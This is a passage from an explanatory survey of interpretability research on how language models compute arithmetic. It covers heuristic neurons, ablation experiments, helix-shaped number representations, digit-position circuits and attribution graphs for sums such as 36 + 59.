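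Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tested a narrower set of rules, each specifying only one digit of the result. With the same threshold, 66 of the 320 most important addition neurons matched any of these rules. This is consistent with the 91%, because the narrower set leaves out ranges, most remainders and everything about operands. But a linear classifier trained on the activations of all 320 neurons together identified each digit of the result with over 90% accuracy, so much of the information about digits must be in neurons that don't follow a clean digit rule.

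### Two sums worked through

On "226 − 68 =", the neuron for results from 150 to 180 and one that favours results ending in 8 are both active. A third, indirect neuron is also active and responds to second operands that are 5 to 25 above a multiple of 50, as 68 is.

The first two rules leave 158, 168 and 178, so at least one more rule is needed to single out 158. It could be a digit pattern with 5 in the tens place, a range from 150 to 160, or a remainder of 2 after division by 3 (168 leaves 0 and 178 leaves 1). The table below uses the digit pattern, and all its weights are invented.

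| Rule | 153 | 158 | 168 | 178 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result from 150 to 180 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Total added to the logit | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

No single rule is enough to identify 158, but 158 is the only number that satisfies all three. The order of the rules doesn't matter because each one only adds to the logits. In this example, a logit lead of 0.8 would make 158 only about 2.2 times as probable as 168, but the real model has many more neurons that can widen the gap.

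For "21 + 17 =", some of the conditions are different and others are the same:

| Condition | 226 − 68 = 158 | 21 + 17 = 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of the result | 150 to 180 | 30 to 60 |
| Tens digit of the result | 5 | 3 |
| Last digit of the result | 8 | 8 |
| Remainder of the result after division by 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Remainder of the result after division by 7 | 4 | 3 |
| First operand at most 50 | No | Yes |
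| Remainder of the second operand after division by 5 | 3 | 2 |

This addition fits the layer-16 neuron for small first operands and a layer-17 neuron that responds when an operand leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 5. The subtraction meets neither condition, and both labels apply only to addition. The two results differ by 120, so they leave the same remainder after division by 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 or 15. Both also end in 8, so patching between these two prompts would miss a neuron that responded to results ending in 8 for both operators. This is one reason to average the effects over many pairs of prompts.

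### Removing the rules

A neuron's label describes when it is active, but doesn't prove that the model depends on it then. Nikankin and colleagues tested for that dependence with two kinds of ablation.

In the first, they chose one rule, such as "the first operand is even", and set the activations of all the neurons with that label to zero. They then measured accuracy on 100 sums that satisfy the rule and 100 that don't, all of which the model had previously answered correctly. The averages over all the rules were:

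| Operator | Accuracy on sums that satisfy the rule | Accuracy on other sums |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 56% | 86% |
| Subtraction | 64% | 88% |
| Multiplication | 80% | 89% |
| Division | 78% | 91% |

They report that removing one heuristic lowered accuracy on matching sums by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other sums, which supports the labels. The difference between the two drops was smallest for multiplication, at nine points.

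Nikankin and colleagues give two reasons why the model still answers most of the matching sums. First, a neuron isn't always active when its rule applies. A neuron for even first operands may be active for most such sums but not for 226 − 68, so removing it doesn't affect that sum. Second, several rules support each answer. In the invented example, removing the tens-digit rule leaves 158, 168 and 178 tied at 2.0. If the model also had a neuron for results from 150 to 160, 158 would still score highest.

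In the second experiment, the researchers therefore removed several rules at once. For each prompt, they used the operands and the correct result to work out which rules should apply. They then removed the neurons with the highest scores for those rules and checked whether the answer changed. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons chosen at random from those whose labels didn't apply to the prompt. This happened in all four models, most strongly in the two Llama models.

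This is better evidence than the first experiment provided because it predicts which neurons matter for an individual sum. But the researchers chose the matching neurons for their high scores and the others at random, so the matching ones may have been more influential in general.

Du and colleagues tried to change the answer to a particular wrong number, which is harder than making the model fail. To confirm that they had the right neurons, they first set their 320 addition neurons to zero, which reduced Llama3-8B's accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%. Removing 320 random neurons had no effect. To change the answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137, they set the 50 most important neurons for the ending 6 to zero, then set the 50 most important neurons for the ending 7 to their average activation on sums that end in 7.

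Over all pairs of endings, this produced the intended last digit 81.4% of the time. The same method worked for 68.1% of attempts on the tens digit, but only 39.0% on the hundreds digit, even with 100 neurons. It changed the last digit less reliably in the other two Llama models tested, succeeding 49.4% of the time in one with 3 billion parameters and 42.3% in Llama3-70B.

Success also depended on how far apart the digits were. Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked 95.2% of the time, compared with 29.9% for changing it to a 4. If each digit had its own independent set of neurons, nearby digits should be no easier to target than distant ones. Du and colleagues suspect that the pattern reflects how the model represents numbers.

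### Why some sums go wrong

Llama3-8B fails on about one multiplication in six and on a few percent of additions and subtractions. To explain these failures, Nikankin and colleagues considered whether too few heuristic neurons apply to the failed problems, or whether the neurons that do apply promote the right answer too weakly.

They compared 50 sums that the model answered correctly with 50 that it got wrong. On average, the sums it got wrong had more heuristic neurons associated with them, which goes against the first explanation. They then multiplied each neuron's activation by the logit that its value vector gives the correct answer, and added up the products. The total was slightly higher for the sums that the model got right. So the failures seem to come from rules that should apply but have little effect, either because the neuron is barely active or because its value vector doesn't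 favour the correct answer.

Suppose the tens-digit neuron in the invented example responds only weakly to 226 − 68 and adds 0.1 instead of 0.8. Then 158 leads 168 by just 0.1, and a small stray contribution could put 168 ahead.

The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The difference was slight, the sample was small, and the total counts only support for the correct answer. The model gives a wrong answer when that answer's logit is higher, so support for competing numbers matters just as much.

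Du and colleagues' interventions provide some further support. Llama3-8B got the last digit wrong in 388 of their additions, and they corrected 213 of these by pushing 50 neurons towards the right digit. This shows that a stronger push from existing neurons is often enough to fix an error. The method can't be used to make the model more accurate, because it requires knowing the right digit in advance.

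### The rules during training

A trained model might still contain traces of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such a method in Pythia, whose developers published copies of the model from many points in its training. They started with the copy from step 23,000, the first they considered good at arithmetic, and continued to the final one at step 143,000.

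The final model's heuristics appeared gradually during training. The share of its heuristic neurons that already had their final label rose steadily from stage to stage. Earlier versions of the model also had heuristic neurons that later disappeared, but these were less important. The neurons that survived to the end accounted for an average of 79% of all heuristic neurons' contribution at each stage.

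They then repeated the ablation by prompt at each stage, using 50 correctly answered sums per operator. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer always brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of random heuristic neurons reduced it much less. Even the earliest copy they examined therefore depended on the matching neurons.

But Pythia-6.9B is a poor model for this purpose because it answers only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions correctly even when fully trained. A model that learned arithmetic well might have developed differently. The experiment also can't show what happened before step 23,000.

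### Do many rules rule out an algorithm?

On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues write that the training results make "the existence of another algorithm-based mechanism unlikely". Deng et al. reach a similar conclusion about multiplication in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*. They found that models first learn shortcuts that need only a few of the input tokens, then add more complex patterns.

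The ablations show that the model needs the heuristic neurons, but those neurons could still be part of an algorithm. If a model followed one general procedure and used different neurons to write out different answers, removing the neurons for results between 150 and 180 would also damage exactly the sums with those results.

We can't settle this from the labels, partly because the categories came from people looking for patterns they could recognise. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also found important neurons whose activation patterns fit none of their types, and these may follow rules nobody has thought of.

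A second difficulty is that most labels describe the result. In Naganna and colleagues' count for addition, neurons matched digit patterns in the result 808 times, its remainders 596 times and its ranges 387 times. They matched operand ranges 167 times and operand remainders 17 times. In subtraction, a neuron can respond to results between 150 and 180 only if its input already contains the approximate difference or its key vector combines the two operands suitably. Either way, some subtraction takes place, and the label "result from 150 to 180" doesn't explain how.

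Two papers propose what this missing step might be. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by a single method. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that heuristic neurons may be fragments of circuits that each handle one digit position.

In some small networks, varied neurons together carry out an algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) studies networks trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number $n$. Hours on a clock add this way with $n = 12$, so 5 hours after 9 is 2. Earlier researchers had found what looked like several different mechanisms in networks trained on this task.

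McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers and found that each neuron's activity rises and falls in a regular wave as the numbers increase. Each neuron is active for a set of numbers that are evenly spaced or nearly so, which makes it work much like a rule about remainders. Neurons with different wavelengths pick out different sets, and the right answer is where these sets overlap. The researchers argue that the apparently different mechanisms are all versions of this one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

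The divisors in Nikankin and colleagues' list can illustrate the exact theorem. Dividing 158 by 7, 11 and 13 leaves remainders of 4, 4 and 2. Because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001, no other whole number from 0 to 1,000 leaves the same three remainders. A model with a reliable neuron for each possible remainder would need only 7 + 11 + 13 = 31 neurons to identify any result in that range. An observer could describe these neurons as 31 separate heuristics or as a single exact method.

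McCracken and colleagues' networks learned only modular addition, so they don't show that Llama3-8B works this way. Llama3-8B's rules overlap and leave gaps, and it makes mistakes that a complete set of remainder rules would avoid. But the small networks do show that a network can use different neurons for different sums and still follow an algorithm. To choose between the two descriptions of Llama3-8B, researchers would need to learn how the result reaches the heuristic neurons and whether the same steps produce it for every pair of operands.

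The choice of numbers limits the conclusion too. Children learn to add long numbers one digit at a time, but these models receive 226 as a single token rather than as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model with one token per digit might give different results. All the operands were also between 0 and 300. Numbers in that range are common in ordinary text, so many of the sums probably appeared in the training data. Longer numbers, which take several tokens, would be a better test of whether the model has a general method.

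## Numbers as helices: one method for every addition

The labels of heuristic neurons don't explain how a model computes the result. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that a model uses the same procedure for every pair of operands. In their account, it represents each number as a set of positions on circles and adds two numbers by adding their angles, as one adds hours on a clock face.

They tested this on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three open models. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. In Nikankin and colleagues' tests, GPT-J scored only 23% and Pythia-6.9B 30%. The operands were smaller this time, and the prompts for these two models began with an instruction to output only a number.

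### From clocks to language models

The idea comes from tiny networks that learn only modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that such a network turns addition into rotation about a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this the Clock algorithm and found another, the Pizza algorithm, in similar networks. In the Pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle and works out which "slice" of the circle it lies in.

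In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for circles in a model that had learned from ordinary text. They trained GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on additions until it answered 99.74% of new ones correctly. Then they broke its logits down into waves, or Fourier features, that rise and fall as the possible answers increase. A wave with a period of 2 raises the logits of either all the even numbers or all the odd ones.

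For 15 + 93, one MLP raised the logits of all even numbers, and other components raised the logits of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 10 or some other number. Slow waves raised the logits of all numbers near 108. The sum of the five strongest waves was enough to pick out 108. When the researchers trained the same network on addition from scratch, it used only the slow waves and was less accurate.

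### The helix formula

On a circle with period $T$, the number $a$ sits at an angle of $360° \times a/T$, and its coordinates are the cosine and sine of that angle. Kantamneni and Tegmark approximate the residual stream at an operand's position with four circles and a straight line:

$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^{\top}$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]$$

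The periods $T_1$ to $T_4$ are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers fit the matrix $C$ by linear regression, and it determines where these nine functions lie in the residual stream. An ordinary helix, like a spiral staircase, combines one circle with steady movement along a line, but here four circles share the line.

| Component | Angle between neighbouring numbers | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
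| Period 2 | 180° | Odd or even |
| Period 5 | 72° | Remainder after division by 5 |
| Period 10 | 36° | Last digit |
| Period 100 | 3.6° | Position within a hundred |
| Linear term | None | Overall size |

The circle with period 100 gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would confuse them. They are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. The numbers 85 and 95 share a position on each of the circles with shorter periods, but are 36° apart on the circle with period 100.

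A straight line alone would have the same problem with neighbours. The researchers fitted one almost perfectly to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 ($R^2$ = 0.997), but when they added numbers by their positions on this line, they got less than 20% of the sums below 100 right. GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right.

The researchers chose the periods partly by looking for peaks in the frequency spectrum of GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 360. They found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, though the peak at 2 disappeared when they included 361. They added a period of 100 because its component was large and because our number system is decimal, so this choice is partly an assumption.

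Such peaks are weak evidence of a method for addition. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found them in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same data. The LSTM had a stronger signal at period 10, but a linear classifier could extract the last digit from the transformer's vectors and did no better than chance on the LSTM's. A periodic pattern in the data can therefore produce peaks in a model's vectors without giving the model usable remainders.

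### Does the model use it?

Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore relied mainly on activation patching. For example, they could run the model on "36 + 59" and save the vector at 36, then run it on "21 + 59" and replace the vector at 21 with a helix approximation of the saved one. If the helix keeps the information the model uses to add, the logit of 95 should rise about as much as it does when they insert the real vector.

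They compared the helix with two other approximations of similar size. One kept only the nine directions in which the vectors vary most, found by principal component analysis (PCA). The other was a polynomial with nine terms. The table shows how much each method raised the right answer's logit at its best layer in GPT-J. Here $a$ is the number whose vector they replaced.

| Task | Real vector | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
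|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| $a - 23$ | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| $a$ divided by 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| $a \times 1.5$ | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of $a$ after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve $x - a = 0$ for $x$ | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the real vector's effect, compared with 74% for PCA and 37% for the polynomial. PCA is a hard baseline to beat because it keeps part of the real vector, while the helix uses only the number $a$. The four circles without the line score 6.83, so most of the useful information is in the circles.

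The researchers also checked that the formula wouldn't fit just any data. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked for the other 20%, and one fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream harmed addition about as much as removing the whole vector. Helices also worked well for the operands in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B.

The helix does worse than PCA on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving for $x$. On integer division, it does no better than a polynomial with no periodic terms. When solving for $x$, the model only has to copy the number, because the answer is $a$ itself. Since the helix does worse than PCA even there, GPT-J's vector for a number must contain something useful that the helix leaves out. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) may partly explain these results. It reports that each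 numerical task uses its own part of the residual stream, although linear transformations largely relate these parts to one another.

Wave-like representations of numbers are common. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers based on sine waves to read numbers from six models in three families. The classifiers were over 90% accurate in most layers, even when the numbers appeared in ordinary prose. When a model got a multiplication or division wrong, the researchers also tried pushing its activations towards the wave pattern for the right answer. This corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors, depending on the layer. The waves therefore affect the output in multiplication and division as well as addition, but this experiment doesn't show how a model multiplies.

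### 36 + 59 in four steps

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the whole procedure only in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. For 36 + 59, it works like this:

1. At their own positions, 36 and 59 each become a helix.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the equals sign.
3. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, 95.
4. MLPs 19 to 27, with a few late heads, read this helix and raise the logit of 95.

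The third step amounts to adding angles and dropping any full turns:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total | After full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° | 0° | Divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° | 180° | Last digit is 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 342° | 95 |

For 76 + 59, the angles on the period-100 circle add up to 273.6° + 212.4° = 486°, which is 126° after subtracting a full turn. Both 35 and 135 are at 126°, and they also share a position on every other circle, so only the linear term distinguishes them.

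GPT-J mostly uses a small share of its components to add this way. Twenty of its 448 attention heads provide 84% of the effect of all 448. Eleven of these mainly carry the operands' helices, five output the helix of the sum, and four do some of both. Eleven MLPs provide 95% of the effect of all 28. The outputs of MLPs 14 to 18 increasingly resemble a helix of the sum, and these MLPs mostly act through later components. From layer 19 onwards, the MLPs affect the logits much more directly. In some layers, a helix for the sum describes the vector at the equals sign better than PCA with 27 directions.

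When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is off by exactly 10 in about 74% of cases. This is consistent with the helix account, because numbers that are 10 apart have identical positions on the three fast circles, and only the period-100 circle and the line separate them. Failing to carry doesn't seem to explain the errors, since answers that were 10 too low were no more likely when the last digits added up to more than 10. The researchers suspect that the errors occur when GPT-J reads the answer from the helix.

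Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, found that when the small model Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong in multiplication, the wrong digit still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. This would make sense if the model stores parity separately from the digit. But similar-sized Llama and Gemma models did not show this pattern, and Bolton and colleagues studied only the models' answers, not their activations.

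### How two angles become one

The attention heads deliver two helices, and something has to turn them into a third. Simple addition of the vectors won't do it, because the coordinates of the combined angle depend on products:

$$\cos(\alpha + \beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

With period 10, 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. The formula gives (−0.809 × 0.809) − (−0.588 × −0.588) = −1, which is the cosine of 180°, the angle for 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that GPT-J may use identities like this one. They identified which MLPs produce the helix of the sum, but they couldn't find the calculation in the model.

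The Pizza algorithm would get the last digit differently. The midpoint between 36 and 59 on the circle lies in the direction of 270°, halfway between 216° and 324°. Doubling 270° gives 540°, which is the same angle as 180° and again means a last digit of 5. This method doesn't require multiplying one operand by the other. On a single circle, it fails for numbers on opposite sides, such as 36 and 51, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Zhong and colleagues found that networks compensate by using several circles at once. One such network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

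Both methods end with a vector at the angle of the sum. A helix for 95 at the equals sign is therefore good evidence that GPT-J adds angles somehow, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the Clock algorithm.

The distinction may not exist even in the small networks that inspired it. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) re-examined two of Zhong and colleagues' published networks, one of each type, and found that the neurons in both formed the same disc of midpoints. They conclude that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice". This agrees with McCracken and colleagues' earlier argument that the apparently different networks follow one procedure.

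In Llama3.1-8B, the multiplication may take place inside individual neurons. Its MLPs are "gated", so each neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream and multiplies them (after passing one through a non-linear function). In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found neurons in which each of these numbers depends on a different operand. They asked the model questions such as what time it will be six hours after 15:00. One neuron's first number is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. About 17 of the 28 neurons they studied separate the operands this way for hours, weekdays and months. For plain sums like "18 + 4 =", though, both numbers in every neuron depend on both operands, so the calculation is harder to follow.

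### Waves that look like rules

Much of the disagreement with the bag of heuristics disappears if heuristic neurons take waves as their input. A neuron's non-linear function can cut off everything below a certain level, which can turn a smooth wave into a simple on-off pattern.

A neuron might respond to a wave with a period of 100 and switch on only near the top. If the wave peaks at 65 and 165, the neuron might be active for results from 50 to 80 and from 150 to 180, which looks like a rule for two ranges. A neuron that switches on only at the peak of a period-5 wave might be active for 3, 8, 13 and so on, which matches a remainder rule. Different neurons would then be active for 36 + 59 and 21 + 17, even though the model uses the same circles and adds the angles in the same way for both sums.

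Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this on the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J, about 1% of the total. With the rest replaced by their averages, the model still answered 80% of the prompts correctly. They described the input to each of these neurons, before its non-linear function, as

$$N(a,b) = \sum_{t} c_t\, t + \sum_{t}\sum_{T} c_{T,t} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi}{T}(t - d_{T,t})\right)$$

where $t$ stands for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$ in turn, and $T$ takes the same four periods as before. The constants $c$ set the strength of each term and $d$ the position of each peak. When the researchers replaced the neurons' real inputs with these formulas, they kept about 75% of the performance. Neurons up to layer 18 mostly read waves in $a$ and $b$, and later ones mostly read waves in $a + b$.

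The best evidence for combining the two accounts comes from Feucht and colleagues, because they studied Llama3.1-8B, a successor to the model in which Nikankin and colleagues described most of their rules. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, 0.2% of the layer, that write strongly to the part of the residual stream containing the sum. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on additions from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

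The 28 neurons fall into separate groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron adds an arrow to its group's circle, with a length that depends on the neuron's activation. The arrows in each group combine into a single arrow that points at the answer's position on that circle. In the period-2 group, one neuron responds when both operands are even and another when one is even and the other odd. Either neuron would look like a heuristic on its own. When the researchers removed both, the model's probabilities shifted from the right answer to its neighbours, as one would expect if the short-period waves separate close numbers.

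The model also uses these neurons for tasks that don't look like addition. When asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only then converts 14 to February. The researchers took the part of the residual stream that holds the sum in a question about months and copied it into an ordinary addition problem. The model then gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100 (here, 14 or 114) in over 60% of cases. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves out the hundreds because such questions never need them. The circles also explain the omission, since 14 and 114 occupy the same position on all six.

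But waves don't account for all of the rules. In subtraction, operands from 0 to 300 allow results up to 300, and a pure period-100 wave that peaks at 165 would also peak at 65 and 265. If a neuron contributed equally around all three peaks, only about a third of its strongest prompts would have results between 150 and 180, well short of the 60% that Nikankin and colleagues required for the label. Their neuron for that range must also depend on a slower wave, the linear term or something else. Rules about divisibility by 8 or 13 don't match any of the periods in the helix or in Feucht and colleagues' groups. Rules about parity, last digits and tens digits match much better because they repeat every 2, 10 and 100 numbers.

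### Where the fits fall short

Llama3.1-8B is the most accurate of the three models, but the helix of the sum works least well for it. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that its gated MLPs may allow other methods, and they note that some of the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B behave unlike any in GPT-J. The Clock could be one of several methods running side by side. Feucht and colleagues' results strengthen the case for waves in Llama, but the researchers concentrated on one layer. After they removed that layer's other neurons, most of the errors were on sums of two large numbers, so they probably missed some neurons with long periods.

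In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) applied stricter tests to the same three models. They compared several possible shapes for the vectors at the equals sign instead of assuming a helix. Wherever the evidence clearly favoured one exact shape, that shape was either a torus, which combines two circles, or a "ribbon", a helix whose radius changes with the number. They see this as refining the helix account.

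Kumar and colleagues also tested what each shape represents, and the results are more troubling. In 23 × 17, the last digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle that seems to represent the last digit may instead represent the 21. The researchers removed such related quantities from the vectors and checked whether the evidence for the shape got stronger. It did in only 19% of 1,330 cases, which covered different quantities, layers and models in both addition and multiplication. Only 46 cases passed this and all their other tests.

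The shapes that failed this test affected the output about as often as those that passed, so failing doesn't mean the model ignores them. Failure is also the expected result when one quantity completely determines another. The finding mainly limits what we can conclude from a good fit. A circle that matches the last digit of the sum may be part of the calculation without being the model's representation of that digit.

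The linear term may also be too simple. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) cites evidence that models represent size on a logarithmic scale, on which 10 and 20 are further apart than 80 and 90. The numbers from 0 to 99 may also be a special case. In GPT-J, a number's position along the direction in which the vectors vary most changes smoothly with its size up to 99, then jumps at 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark concluded that the model seems to represent three-digit numbers in a different space. They had kept the operands below 100 so that every answer would be a single token in all three models, and they argue that the jump justifies this restriction.

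The same break exists in other models. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between the vectors for numbers from 70 to 130 in six models. In all six, a logarithmic scale matched the distances better with a fixed extra gap between two-digit and three-digit numbers. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, this gap improved the correlation by 0.32 on average, compared with only 0.02 for a gap at 150, where the number of digits doesn't change. Llama has a single token for every number in this range, so a change in the number of tokens can't be the cause.

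Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiments don't cover 226 − 68, because 226 is beyond the break and the only subtraction they tested was subtracting 23 from numbers up to 99.

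## Digit position, carries and rough size

*Modular Arithmetic* presents evidence that Llama3-8B adds 347 and 231 column by column, using different neurons for the hundreds, tens and units, even though it receives 347 as a single token. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) had already found a similar division in a much smaller network, a one-layer transformer trained only on addition, which works on the digits in parallel and uses different algorithms for different positions.

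### Separate neurons for each digit

To find the neurons for each position, the *Modular Arithmetic* researchers gave each model 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions with three-digit numbers. They avoided carries, so that no column would affect the next. They then grouped the prompts by the pair of digits in one position. For the units, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 belong together because all three contain 7 + 1. A neuron that helps to produce the last digit should have similar activations within a group and different ones between groups. The Fisher score measures this:

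$$F_d = \frac{\sum_c N_c\,(\mu_c - \mu)^2}{\sum_c N_c\,\sigma_c^2}$$

Here $c$ is a pair of digits at position $d$, and $N_c$ is the number of prompts with that pair. The neuron's activation has mean $\mu_c$ and variance $\sigma_c^2$ on those prompts, and mean $\mu$ over all prompts.

The researchers tried cut-offs from 0.4 to 1.0. An unrelated neuron would score only about 0.06 in a test of this size, so chance can't explain the selection. But the groups are so large that about 60% of neurons in the relevant layers of Llama3-8B belong to a group for some digit of an addition. Many of these neurons may respond to a digit without affecting the answer much, since a far smaller share was enough for Nikankin and colleagues' circuit.

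The researchers then tested whether each group of neurons controls its own digit. For example, they could run the model on 123 + 456 = 579 and copy in activations from 123 + 562 = 685. Copying only the hundreds neurons should change the answer to 679, only the tens neurons to 589, and only the units neurons to 575. The table shows how often the model switched to exactly the intended number across 200 pairs of sums.

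| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama3-70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama3-70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

These figures are for the best cut-off in each case, so they slightly overstate the effect. For additions in Llama3-8B, swapping the hundreds neurons raised the average probability of the intended answer from 0.2% to 45.8%, far more than it raised that of other mixtures of the two results. But the original answer's probability fell by 77 percentage points, and about 25 of those points went to outputs that don't combine the digits of the two results at all, so the swap also disrupted the calculation. In Llama3-70B, the original answer's probability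 fell by only 15 to 41 points. Over 60% of that loss went to the intended answer in every case, so the effect was weak but fairly specific.

The neurons also differ between operations. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each layer of Llama3-8B, addition and subtraction share an average of 19% for the units, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds. Nikankin and colleagues found a much larger overlap of roughly 70%, but they ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, whereas the Fisher score ranks them by how well they distinguish digits.

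A hundreds neuron may respond to the approximate size of the result rather than to its hundreds digit. Every number from 500 to 599 has 5 as its hundreds digit, so a neuron that responds to size would also get a high score for the hundreds. The swaps can't distinguish the two possibilities.

### Rules as fragments of digit circuits

*Modular Arithmetic* proposes that heuristic neurons may be parts of these digit circuits. A neuron for results that leave a remainder of 4 after division by 5 would belong to the units circuit, because that remainder depends only on the last digit. A neuron for results from 200 to 290 would belong mainly to the hundreds circuit. To check this, the researchers looked at the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each digit position in ten layers of Llama3-8B. One units neuron responds to even results, and one tens neuron responds when the first operand's tens digit is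 0. A hundreds neuron responds to results from 900 to 999.

This is suggestive, but the researchers chose these neurons because they respond to digits, so they were likely to find digit patterns. Other rules fit the proposal less well. Whether a number is divisible by 7 or 13 depends on all its digits, and whether it falls between 150 and 180 depends on both its hundreds and tens digits. Most of the important addition neurons in Du and colleagues' experiments matched no rule about a single digit of the result. Digit circuits may therefore explain some of the heuristics, but probably not most of them.

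### A rough size and a last digit

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, divides 36 + 59 in a different way. One path estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit. Researchers traced these paths using a transcoder that covers all the model's layers. They drew an attribution graph, which is a diagram of the features active on one prompt and of how strongly each affects later features and the answer. In simplified form, the graph shows four steps:

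1. Some features respond to the last digits of the operands, 6 and 9. Others respond to their approximate sizes.
2. A feature for "about 36 plus about 60" activates a feature for sums near 92.
3. A feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activates a feature for sums that end in 5.
4. Together, these activate features for 95.

If "near 92" means from 88 to 97, the only number in that range that ends in 5 is 95. The model never has to carry a 1, because the rough size already determines the tens digit. But an inaccurate estimate, such as 80 to 89, would lead to 85, which is off by exactly 10. Errors of exactly 10 were also the most common kind in GPT-J.

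The feature in step 3 works like an entry in a table of one-digit sums. The model needs such entries because of how an ordinary neuron or transcoder feature combines its inputs. Suppose a feature's total input is one part from each operand, $f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$, and the feature is active when this is positive. Then

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

If a feature adds a contribution from each addend and is active when the total is positive, its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 together equal its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active for the first two sums must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't respond to all sums equal to 5 and no others. An earlier set of features has to recognise particular pairs first. These earlier features are part of the step that the bag of heuristics doesn't explain. A gated neuron multiplies two numbers, so it may avoid this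 restriction.

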